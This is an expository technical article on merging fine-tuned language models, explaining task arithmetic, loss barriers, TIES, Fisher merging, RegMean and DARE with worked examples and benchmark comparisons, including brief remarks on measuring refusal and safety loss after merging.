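# Parameter interference and capability loss in merged language models

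## How fine-tuned models are merged and how loss is measured

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a current language model, that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes from its input. The main appeal of merging is that the merged model is the same size as each of the original models and takes the same compute to run. A company with one model for maths and another for code can hope to serve both from a single model. In practice, the merged model is often worse at maths than the maths model and worse at code than the code model. Part of that shortfall comes from interference, in which the changes training made to a weight in one model cancel, dilute or overwhelm the changes made to the same weight in another.

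The models combined in a merge nearly always started as copies of the same model. Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue training it on a smaller, narrower dataset. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and anyone can repeat it with different data, so one base model yields many specialists. "Base model" here means the specialists' shared starting point, even if it has already been trained as a chat assistant. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) counted over 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that were fine-tuned from the same version of BERT, an early language model.

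### Task vectors, averaging and task arithmetic

Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights, laid out as one long list, and $\theta_i$ for the weights of specialist $i$. The task vector of that specialist is the difference

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0 .$$

Each entry records how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved one weight. The simplest way to merge $n$ specialists is to average them:

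$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i .$$

Task arithmetic, the method that Ilharco and colleagues proposed, instead adds up the task vectors, scales the sum and puts it back on top of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{TA}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i .$$

The number $\lambda$ is the merge coefficient. Its users normally pick it by trying several values on held-out data.

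Averaging is task arithmetic with a merge coefficient of $1/n$. Substituting $\theta_0 + \tau_i$ for each $\theta_i$ in the average gives $\theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tau_i$, because the $n$ copies of $\theta_0$, divided by $n$, leave one $\theta_0$. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small models for finance and the Thai language, states the same identity for unequal weights, which holds as long as the weights sum to one.

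Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a maths specialist and 0.48 in a code specialist, so its entries in the task vectors are +0.06 and −0.02. Averaging gives 0.52, and task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 gives 0.54. Neither method reproduces either specialist's value, because the two changes have opposite signs (a sign conflict) and partly cancel. Even if the weight had not changed in the code specialist, averaging would have halved the maths specialist's change. With eight specialists, seven of them leaving the weight unchanged, only an eighth of the change would remain. A larger merge coefficient makes up for this dilution. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.4 as the usual recommendation when there is no data for tuning, more than three times the 1/8 implied by averaging eight models. But a larger coefficient also amplifies every other update in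 the sum, including redundant ones, which hardly affect the performance of the specialist they came from, and it moves the merged model further from the base.

### Why a shared base matters

Nothing in this algebra guarantees a working model. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and the point halfway between two good networks could easily be a useless one. The standard check is to move along the straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss at each step. ("Loss" in this technical sense is the error score that training tries to reduce, which is a different thing from the loss of a skill.) The loss barrier is the highest value on the line minus the average of the two ends:

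$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the two models lie in one low-loss region, or basin, and researchers speak of linear mode connectivity.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this check on image classifiers. Pairs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights showed no barrier, while pairs trained from scratch showed one even when both runs began from identical random weights. A common starting point is therefore not enough, and shared training seems to be the deciding factor. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives the usual explanation, drawn from earlier work: after an early phase of common training, runs that continue separately no longer depend much on the order in which they see their data, and end up with a low-loss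 line between them. Fine-tuned models share nearly all of their training. They also stay close together, which helps keep the loss between them low. Song and Zheng's survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a bound under which the extra loss at the midpoint grows at most with the square of the distance between the two models.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe a further obstacle to merging separately trained models. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore hold similar features in different positions, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging,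 which removed the barrier between two separately trained image classifiers. Models fine-tuned from the same base model rarely need this reordering, since each neuron keeps the position it had in the base model.

Reordering alone does little to lower the barrier in large language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, found a barrier of 4.60 between separately trained versions of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. This loss is logarithmic, so at the worst point on the line the model gives the correct next token roughly a hundredth of the probability that the two original models do. Matching the models by the similarity of their weights left the barrier at 4.75. It fell to 0.23 only when they trained the alignment itself, letting both models rotate and rescale their internal coordinates without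 changing their outputs. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, studied specialists that share a base model. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models for five domains, and the average barrier between pairs stayed below 0.35 even after five times the ideal amount of training. The comparison is rough, because the test data differ and these specialists had changed only through small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters), which restrict how much a model can change.

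Both halves of the rule have exceptions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers that started from the same BERT model and differed only in random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of a new output layer. Some pairs had large barriers between them. The models fell into clusters, and on one task, one cluster relied on which words two sentences share while another used syntax. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) showed that separately trained networks can be averaged without reordering if they are wide enough and the confidence of the outputs is recalibrated.

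In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how far a language model's weights can move before it leaves the low-loss region. When they moved the weights in random directions, benchmark scores stayed flat up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The flat region was wider in larger models. Moving the weights in a direction chosen to do the most damage ruined a model almost at once, and fine-tuning directions fell between those extremes. A task vector is not a random direction, so the width of the flat region is encouraging for merging but is little help in predicting how a particular merge will perform.

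A low barrier is also weaker evidence of retained skill when the parents have different skills. Suppose the maths specialist has a loss of 1 on maths problems and the code specialist has a loss of 2. A merged model with a loss of 1.5 on those problems has no barrier, because it matches the parents' average, but it has kept only half of the maths specialist's advantage.

### From model soups to present practice

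Merging began as a way to improve performance on a single task. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using different training settings each time. They then averaged the models' weights and called the result a soup. Normal practice was to keep only the best model. Every model in the soup had learned the same task, so one skill could not interfere with another.

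Task arithmetic followed in December of the same year and combined models fine-tuned for different tasks. Ilharco and colleagues merged CLIP models, each fine-tuned on one of eight kinds of image, from satellite pictures to traffic signs. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, and they speculated that this was why the vectors could be added with so little interference. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

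Hobbyists merge models with free tools such as MergeKit, and companies use merging as a step in building production models such as Cohere's Command A. In *Occamy-1.0*, the Accio Team (2026) published numbers for a merged model designed for long office tasks. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained a "Marathon" specialist for long tasks and a "Sprint" specialist for a broader range of shorter ones, took the plain average of the two, and trained the result further. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a company built its in-house model in a similar way, merging three specialists along an arc between their weights rather than a straight line. Developers also average successive snapshots of a single training run, as in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), but this is closer to the soups and raises few of the same problems.

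### Four yardsticks

The measured loss from a merge depends on what the merged model is compared with, and the literature uses at least four comparisons. On WildClawBench, a test of long tasks done with software tools, the Accio Team's starting Qwen model scored 40.40, the Sprint specialist 45.29, the Marathon specialist 50.76, and the model made by averaging the two specialists 48.28.

The most common yardstick is each specialist on its own task. Ilharco and colleagues divided the merged model's accuracy by the specialist's and reported 98.9% on average for pairs of tasks and 91.2% for the best merge of all eight. Such percentages flatter the merge, because the base model does not start from zero. The largest CLIP model in those experiments averaged 64.8% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning and 94.0% after it, so a "merge" that added nothing at all would already keep about 69%. It is better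 to count only what fine-tuning gained, as Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, do:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{merged} - \text{base}}{\text{specialist} - \text{base}} .$$

By simple division the Occamy average keeps 95% of the Marathon specialist's WildClawBench score. By this formula it keeps 76% of the gain.

The base model's score is the lowest baseline for judging a merge. Occamy's average is well above it, but some merges do not exceed it. A merge that scores far below its own base model is a destructive merge.

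For someone deciding whether to merge at all, the comparison that matters is with the best single specialist, since that model is already available. Unlike the first yardstick, this one uses the same specialist for every task. The Occamy average falls short of it on WildClawBench, though it beat both parents on AutomationBench, a test of workflow automation. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar split. Their soup of all 72 models scored 79.97% on ImageNet, below the best single model's 80.38%, but 51.45% on five test sets of unfamiliar kinds of picture, above the single model's 47.83%.

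The last comparison is with a model trained on all the tasks together, which one would build if the data and money were available. Yadav and colleagues found that with T5-base, a small language model, the specialists averaged 82.8 on their own tasks and the jointly trained model averaged 83.6. Merging by averaging scored 65.9, and merging by task arithmetic scored 73.2.

A merged model can score below a jointly trained one for reasons other than interference. Zhou and Rodolà merged two adapters trained, in different ways, to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They then tested the merges on a task neither adapter had been trained for, recovering a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. Neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, while the merges ranged from 6.2% to 12.6% and the jointly trained model reached 23.7%. On the classification task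 that was in the training, the best of these merges kept 84% of the jointly trained model's skill. The parents' weight changes were almost perpendicular and interfered little, but joint training had produced something that no weighted sum of those changes contains.

### Measuring safety

Safety needs its own measures. A static refusal test gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, each once, and counts how many it declines to carry out. Kozodoi and colleagues score safety this way, using requests from a public collection named HarmBench. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. Researchers report it for plain requests as well as for requests with an attack added, such as wording designed to get around the model's training. They have to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, separately because a model that refuses everything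 gets a perfect score on a static refusal test.

Measured safety loss also depends on the baseline and the metric. Fine-tuning can weaken safety before any merging. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised a chat model's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. If a merged model is less safe than its base, the specialists may already have been less safe before merging. Refusal rate and attack success rate add up to 100% only if the grader counts every answer as either a refusal or a successful attack. A badly damaged model that produces gibberish neither refuses nor helps, so it would look very safe on attack success rate alone.

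## Merging seven and eleven task models: sign conflicts and TIES

The standard explanation of interference comes from a 2023 paper by Yadav and colleagues, which also introduced TIES, a merging method based on that explanation. Researchers already knew that a merged model falls further behind a jointly trained one as more models are merged. Yadav and colleagues proposed that the individual weights suffer from sign conflicts and from redundant updates, which, when averaged in, shrink the updates that other specialists depend on.

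### The evidence for the two causes

Their main test bed was eleven specialists built on T0-3B, a language model with three billion weights that can carry out tasks described in plain words. Each specialist is T0-3B, with its weights unchanged, plus a small adapter called (IA)³, which Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. The adapter is a list of multipliers that scale some of the signals inside each layer. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, the multipliers amount to about 0.02% of T0-3B's weights, or some 600,000 numbers. Merging the specialists means merging these lists, and each entry of a task vector is how far one multiplier moved from its starting value.

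To test for redundancy, Yadav and colleagues kept the 20% of entries in each task vector with the largest magnitude and reset the other parameters to their values before fine-tuning. Average performance over the eleven tasks stayed about the same, so the other 80% of the changes were redundant, at least for the task each model was fine-tuned on.

They then counted sign conflicts among the entries that survived this trimming. Conflicts appeared with only two models, and their share rose steadily as the number of models grew to eleven. Some of that rise is bound to happen. Suppose each specialist kept a random fifth of its entries and gave each a random sign. A weight escapes conflict only if no specialist raises it or no specialist lowers it, so the expected share of conflicts among $n$ models is

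$$1 - 2(0.9)^n + (0.8)^n ,$$

which is 2% for two models and 46% for eleven. A rising curve is what unrelated changes would produce, and it doesn't by itself show that the tasks compete for the same weights.

Yadav and colleagues also found that when only one specialist had changed a weight substantially, the averaged change was small, because the other specialists contributed values near zero. It was also small when the specialists were evenly split on the sign. They concluded that both kinds of interference reduce skill by shrinking the changes that matter, and they designed TIES to prevent this.

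### Trim, elect sign, disjoint mean

TIES combines the task vectors $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ in three steps. It first trims each vector, keeping the largest $k$% of entries by absolute size and setting the others to zero. Call the result $\hat\tau_i$. For each weight $p$ it then elects a sign by adding up the surviving entries:

$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\tau_i^{\,p}\Big).$$

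Larger changes count for more in this vote, so one big increase can outvote two small decreases. The last step is the disjoint mean, which averages only the entries that agree with the elected sign:

$$\tau_{\text{TIES}}^{\,p} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A^p|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal A^p}\hat\tau_i^{\,p}, \qquad \mathcal A^p=\{\,i : \operatorname{sgn}(\hat\tau_i^{\,p})=\gamma^p\,\}.$$

The average excludes entries whose sign lost the vote and the zeros left by trimming, so they no longer dilute the rest. The merged model is $\theta_0 + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{TIES}}$, where $\lambda$ is the merge coefficient as before. The recommended settings are $k = 20$ and $\lambda = 1$.

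Three specialists with four weights each are enough to show the effect. Here TIES keeps the two largest entries of each vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Task vector B | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Task vector C | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
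| B after trimming | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C after trimming | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | + |
| **TIES** | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Only one specialist made a large change to each of weights 1, 3 and 4. Averaging keeps about a third of that change, and TIES keeps all of it. On weight 2, the combined negative change from B and C outweighs A's change of +0.6, so TIES produces a merged change of −0.45. Averaging also produces a negative change, but only −0.1. If A's task depends on increasing that weight, TIES harms performance on the task more than averaging does.

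The TIES update is also about three times as long as the average (1.46 against 0.47, taking the square root of the summed squares), and this explains much of the contrast between the two rows. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 adds the three vectors and gives (0.9, −0.3, 0.65, 0.8), which is close to the TIES result without any trimming or voting. Comparing TIES with a plain average therefore tests both the choice of entries and the size of the step.

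*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with only two specialists, the TIES vote keeps whichever of two conflicting entries has the larger magnitude and discards the other.

### Fisher merging and RegMean

Yadav and colleagues compared TIES with averaging, task arithmetic and two older methods that use data to decide which weights matter.

Matena and Raffel (2021) proposed the earlier of these in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. They treat each specialist's weights as an estimate with some uncertainty, and look for the single set of weights that is most probable under all the estimates together. If every weight in every specialist is equally uncertain, the answer is the plain average. Fisher merging replaces that assumption with a measured importance $F_i^p$ for each weight $p$ in specialist $i$, and takes a weighted average:

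$$\theta_{\text{Fisher}}^{\,p} = \frac{\sum_i F_i^{\,p}\,\theta_i^{\,p}}{\sum_i F_i^{\,p}} .$$

A weight's importance is the average squared gradient, with respect to that weight, of the log-probability that the model assigns to its answers. It is large when a small change to the weight would alter the model's output a lot. If a weight is 0.56 in a maths specialist and 0.48 in a code specialist, with importances of 9 and 1, plain averaging gives 0.52, while Fisher merging gives 0.552, much nearer the maths value. When both specialists depend heavily on the weight, the result is still a compromise between them. Computing the importances takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples.

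RegMean, which Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, tries to match what the specialists compute instead of their weights. It handles each linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights) separately. Let $W_i$ be that matrix in specialist $i$, and let the rows of $X_i$ be the inputs that reach the layer when the specialist processes its own training data. RegMean looks for the matrix $W$ whose outputs are closest, in total squared error, to each specialist's outputs on that specialist's inputs. This is ordinary least-squares regression, with the solution

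$$W = \Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\,W_i .$$

Whoever trained a specialist model can publish the product $X_i^{\top}X_i$ and keep the data private, although these products take up about as much memory as the model.

RegMean averages all parameters outside the linear layers. An (IA)³ adapter has no linear layers, so on the eleven-task test RegMean is the same as averaging, and the two have identical scores on every task. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (Tam, Bansal and Raffel, 2023) leaves RegMean out of its adapter experiments for this reason.

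### Results on eleven and seven tasks

The eleven T0-3B tasks include choosing the right ending for a story, judging whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For a second language test, Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of T5-Large, an older text-to-text model, on seven similar tasks. In both tests, they chose the merge coefficients using validation data. The "gain kept" columns show the result of applying the retention formula to the average scores.

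| | T0-3B adapters, 11 tasks | Gain kept | T5-Large, 7 tasks | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 0% | 51.7 | 0% |
| Averaging | 58.0 | 17% | 59.6 | 21% |
| Fisher merging | 62.2 | 43% | 64.6 | 35% |
| RegMean | 58.0 | 17% | 73.2 | 58% |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9 | 53% | 73.3 | 58% |
| TIES | 66.4 | 69% | 76.9 | 68% |
| Specialists, each on its own task | 71.4 | 100% | 88.8 | 100% |
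| Joint training | 73.1 | 111% | 88.1 | 98% |

TIES performed best among the merging methods in both tests but still lost about a third of the gains from fine-tuning. Joint training lost almost none of those gains, so one model of this size can learn all the tasks.

Most of the improvement over averaging came from the merge coefficient, which is the only difference between task arithmetic and averaging. On T5-Large, a better coefficient alone added 13.7 points, and the full TIES procedure added another 3.6. On the T0-3B adapters, the gains were 5.9 and 2.5 points. Dilution harmed the plain average more than the problems that trimming and voting fixed did.

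The averages also obscure large differences between tasks. On WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, the T5-Large base model scored 71.0 without fine-tuning and the specialist scored 96.0. Both merges scored lower than the base model, with TIES at 64.9 and task arithmetic at 59.1. In the eleven-task merge, however, TIES beat the specialist on the second part of ANLI, a three-part test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 51.3 to 46.5. That merge also included specialists for the other two parts, which probably helped.

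TIES led task arithmetic by less on T5-Base, the next size down, scoring 73.9 to 73.2. Without validation data for tuning, TIES fell to 69.7 on that model, at least 3.5 points behind task arithmetic with its recommended coefficient of 0.4. On T5-Large, TIES still led without tuning, 74.4 to 73.5, and it also led on two sizes of CLIP image model.

Yadav and colleagues then merged subsets of the seven T5-Large specialists to measure how the loss grows with the number of tasks. With two tasks, TIES and task arithmetic both kept nearly all of the specialists' accuracy, while averaging lost about 10%. All three methods declined as tasks were added, and task arithmetic declined faster than TIES. The difference in their best scaling coefficients may explain this. For task arithmetic, the best value was close to 1 with two tasks but only 0.5 with all seven, which halved each specialist's changes.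 The best value for TIES did not fall this way and was 1.7 with all seven. TIES takes a disjoint mean instead of adding the vectors, so the length of the merged vector grows much less with the number of models, and users have less reason to lower the coefficient.

Tam and colleagues, three of the five TIES authors, ran a similar comparison later in 2023 and got a different ranking. On the same seven tasks, using a variant of T5-Large with extra training in predicting ordinary text, TIES scored 69.6, task arithmetic 71.9 and RegMean 78.9. Task arithmetic beat TIES in all four of their language comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. TIES still beat task arithmetic on the CLIP models, but RegMean did much better than either. RegMean scored 82.0 on the smaller CLIP model, although the TIES paper had reported 71.8 for the same method on the same published specialists. The scores for TIES and task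 arithmetic were identical in the two papers, so the original comparison seems to have used a weak version of RegMean.

Tam and colleagues' own method, which solves RegMean's equations step by step from a task-arithmetic starting point, reached 81.5 on the seven tasks, against 84.5 for joint training. Unlike TIES, it uses statistics about each specialist's inputs. Few people publish these with their models, so TIES is easier to apply to models downloaded from the internet.

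### How much the signs contribute

Two experiments in the TIES paper concern signs. In one, Yadav and colleagues took each T0-3B specialist by itself and randomly reversed the signs of some of its changes. When they reversed entries among the largest 20% or 30%, performance fell steadily as the probability of reversal rose. Reversing entries among the remaining 70% or 80% had little effect. The large changes clearly need the correct sign. But reversing an entry shifts the weight by twice the size of the original change, so large entries would do more damage in this test even if sign had no special importance. Averaging also usually shrinks a large change rather than reversing it. Unlike averaging, TIES can replace a specialist's large change with an equally large one in the opposite direction, as happened to A in the worked example.

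In the other experiment, they trained a joint adapter on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its changes in place of the elected ones, while still taking the sizes of the changes from the specialists. The merge then scored 72.0, compared with 66.4 for ordinary TIES, 71.4 for the specialists and 73.1 for the joint adapter. This is the best evidence in the paper that signs matter, because correcting them closed most of the gap to joint training. The method isn't practical, since anyone who has trained the joint model doesn't need the merge. It also uses a lot of outside information, because the signs of some 600,000 multipliers describe the joint solution in detail, including which specialist's change to drop at each one, and this can't be determined from the specialists' own weights.

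A version with less training data gained much less. Yadav and colleagues trained a joint adapter on 32 examples per task, starting from the average of the specialists, and used its signs in the merge. The merged model scored 67.7, a little over a point better than ordinary TIES. When they trained the joint adapter from scratch on the same examples, the gain was only 0.1 points.

They also removed the parts of TIES one at a time and measured the result on validation data:

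| | T5-Base | T0-3B adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without electing signs | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Without the disjoint mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without tuning the coefficient | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Electing signs added 1.4 points on T5-Base and 1.1 on the adapters. Trimming added 1.5 on T5-Base and almost nothing on the adapters, even though the original evidence for redundancy came from the adapters. The scaling coefficient mattered most on both, followed by the disjoint mean, and both of these components affect the length of the update. Removing the disjoint mean puts the trimmed zeros back into the average, which shortens the update most where only one specialist made a large change.

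This suggests giving a plain sum its best coefficient and seeing how much of the TIES advantage is left. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, did so on Laya, a 421-million-weight classifier that picks one of several listed options. They trained specialists for four skills, such as ignoring instructions planted in the text and coping with long, padded inputs. They measured both the weight changes and the gains in skill relative to an ordinary fine-tune of the same model. Averaging the four specialists kept 52% of their gains. TIES kept 64% at its recommended settings and 76% at its best coefficient. A plain sum kept 75% at its best coefficient, 0.5. Both of these best merges also gained 1.1 points on general questions. Since they tried only a few settings of each method and picked the best on the test questions, TIES and the plain sum should count as tied.

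The plain sum was more sensitive to the coefficient than TIES. At a coefficient of 1 it kept only 42% of the gains and lost 9 points of general accuracy, while TIES worked well at both 1 and 1.5. Yadav and colleagues saw the same pattern when they merged T5 models. Over the coefficients they tried, accuracy ranged from 68% to 75% for TIES and from 55% to 75% for task arithmetic. On these small models, the main benefit of TIES seems to be that a poorly chosen coefficient does less harm. This benefit may not carry over to larger models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the TIES update lengthens and accuracy falls as the coefficient rises.

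### Conflict without loss

If sign conflicts cause loss of skill, models trained on the same task should have fewer of them. In an appendix, Yadav and colleagues tested this by downloading ten BERT models for each of three tasks and counting the conflicts among models for the same task. The rates were similar to those among the eleven different-task specialists and rose in the same way as models were added. They attribute this to large networks having many more weights than they need, which lets different training runs reach the same skill by changing the same weights in different directions. The comparison is loose because the same-task models were whole BERT models, while the different-task specialists were T0-3B adapters.

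Even so, sign conflicts between models trained on the same task are a problem for the diagnosis, because these models have no competing skills that could explain the conflicts. Wortsman and colleagues' model soups showed that merging such models often does no harm. Yadav and colleagues also merged same-task BERT models. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, averaging all ten models scored 59.9, task arithmetic 71.8 and TIES 72.2. Changing the coefficient recovered 11.9 points, and resolving the conflicts added 0.4. Of the other two tasks, TIES scored 0.8 points higher than task arithmetic on one and 0.4 points lower on the other.

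Khan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using one model and one training procedure throughout. They measured the alignment between task vectors by cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.42 for two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds and 0.41 for runs of different recipes, so the task vectors of same-skill and different-skill models were about equally aligned. Yet averaging four same-recipe models caused no measurable loss, while averaging the four specialists lost about half of their gains.

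Dilution accounts for much of that loss. When Khan and colleagues moved the ordinary fine-tune halfway towards a single specialist, it picked up 67% of that specialist's gain on average. Averaging two specialists, which also halves the strength of each, kept 75%. Adding the second specialist had a clear effect in only two of twelve cases, and in both the skill improved. The four specialists share about four fifths of their training data, so less similar tasks could well interfere more.

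Signs are also a noisy thing to count. For two vectors of random noise with cosine $c$, the expected share of matching signs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}.$$

Khan and colleagues applied this formula to the specialists' differences from the ordinary fine-tune. It predicted 65.0% agreement, and they observed 66.5%. They estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of such a difference comes from the specialist's recipe and the rest from the random seed, so conflicts counted over all the weights are mostly noise.

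The same formula predicts that perpendicular vectors will disagree in sign on about half of their weights. Ilharco and colleagues had suggested that task vectors add up well because they are nearly perpendicular, which is hard to explain if every conflict does damage. A layer with two inputs and one output shows how a conflict can be harmless. Suppose specialist A's data always has the form (1, 1), and A changes the two weights by (0.6, 0.6), which raises its output by 1.2. Specialist B's data has the form (1, −1), and B changes the weights by (−0.5, 0.5), which lowers its output by 1.0. The vectors are perpendicular and conflict on the first weight. Their plain sum, (0.1, 1.1), hardly changes the first weight but preserves both skills, since it still raises the output by 1.2 on A's data and lowers it by 1.0 on B's. TIES without trimming elects a plus sign for both weights and produces (0.6,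 0.55). This raises the output by 1.15 on A's data but loses B's skill, because the output on B's data rises by 0.05 instead of falling by 1.0.

The result in this example depends on how the changes act on the inputs each specialist receives. RegMean uses that information and TIES does not, which may partly explain RegMean's large lead in Tam and colleagues' comparison.

Sign conflict is still the standard explanation for performance loss in merged models. Song and Zheng's 2026 survey says that conflicts correlate strongly with performance loss, citing the TIES paper. The TIES paper shows that conflict and loss both rise with the number of models, which is a weaker finding. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) provides some later support. It reports fewer conflicts between specialists trained by reinforcement learning than between specialists trained on example answers, and links this to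 better merging. But the conflict rate has been a poor way to tell good merges from bad ones. In *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (2025), it was between 0.43 and 0.45 for every pair of BERT specialists tested, too narrow a range to distinguish the pairs. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that the conflict rate did not significantly predict how much performance a merge loses, whereas the distance between the specialists' internal activations did.

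## Dropping most of the updates at random: DARE and its variants

TIES keeps the largest entries of each task vector and treats the small ones as redundant. DARE, short for "drop and rescale", removes entries at random, regardless of size. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that a specialist could lose 90%, and sometimes 99%, of its updates this way and keep most of its skill. They proposed dropping updates from each specialist before a merge so that fewer would collide. Specialists do tolerate heavy dropping if fine-tuning has changed them only slightly, but the evidence that dropping reduces interference is much weaker.

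### Drop and rescale

DARE treats each specialist separately, before any merging. It sets each entry $\tau_j$ of the task vector to zero with probability $p$, the drop rate, and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\tau_j}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

Any merging method can then combine the thinned task vectors. The division keeps the expected update the same, since $(1-p)\cdot\tau_j/(1-p)=\tau_j$. But it also adds random variation. The expected square of an entry is now $\tau_j^2/(1-p)$, so the variance is

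$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau_j)=\frac{\tau_j^2}{1-p}-\tau_j^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau_j^2 .$$

Dropping 90% of the updates and multiplying the rest by 10 makes the expected squared length of the task vector ten times as large. The resulting vector is about 3.2 times as long as the original and points in a very different direction (the cosine between them is only about 0.32).

A model can survive this because each layer adds up the effects of many weights. Let $x_j$ be the input that weight $j$ multiplies, so that its update contributes $c_j=\tau_j x_j$ to one of the layer's outputs. DARE leaves the expected sum of these contributions unchanged and gives it a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$. Relative to the original sum, the typical error is

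$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\,r}\,,\qquad r=\frac{\sum_j c_j^2}{\big(\sum_j c_j\big)^2}.$$

With 5,000 equal contributions, $r$ is 1/5,000 and the error at a 90% drop rate is about 4%. If a single entry supplies the whole change, $r$ is 1 and the error is three times the change itself, because the change disappears nine times out of ten and is otherwise ten times its original size. The ratio $r$ is also high when contributions cancel one another, but the resulting error does little harm if the updates are tiny compared with the base model's weights.

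Yu and colleagues justified DARE on the grounds that it leaves the expected output unchanged. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) objected that users draw the random entries to drop only once, so how far the output deviates from its expected value also matters. They proved a bound on this deviation that grows with the square root of $\sum_j c_j^2$ and, at high drop rates $p$, with $1/\sqrt{1-p}$.

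### How much could be dropped

Yu and colleagues tested DARE on specialists from the Llama family. The 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath still did well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at a drop rate of 99%, but the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed at that rate. Not every large model tolerated high drop rates, however. The largest version of WizardLM, an instruction-following specialist, declined sharply at 90% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions.

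Rescaling the remaining updates was essential. At a drop rate of 90%, the internal activations of the smallest WizardMath kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original ones, compared with about 0.68 without rescaling. Yu and colleagues also tried keeping the largest updates, as TIES does, but this usually worked less well than random dropping, and rescaling made it worse. A 7-billion-weight model scored 46.70 on GSM8K after they removed the smallest 70% of its updates, but only 0.37 when they also rescaled the rest. The largest 30% of entries account for much more than 30% of the total change, so dividing them by 0.3 makes the total too large.

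DARE worked when the updates were small, usually within 0.002, but failed on larger updates in a test with WizardCoder-Python-13B. This model is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. Its updates were mostly within 0.0002 when measured from CodeLlama, but often above 0.01 when measured from Llama 2. Dropping 10% of the updates measured from Llama 2 lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 63.41 to zero. Choosing the wrong base model can therefore ruin a fine-tuned model even before it is merged.

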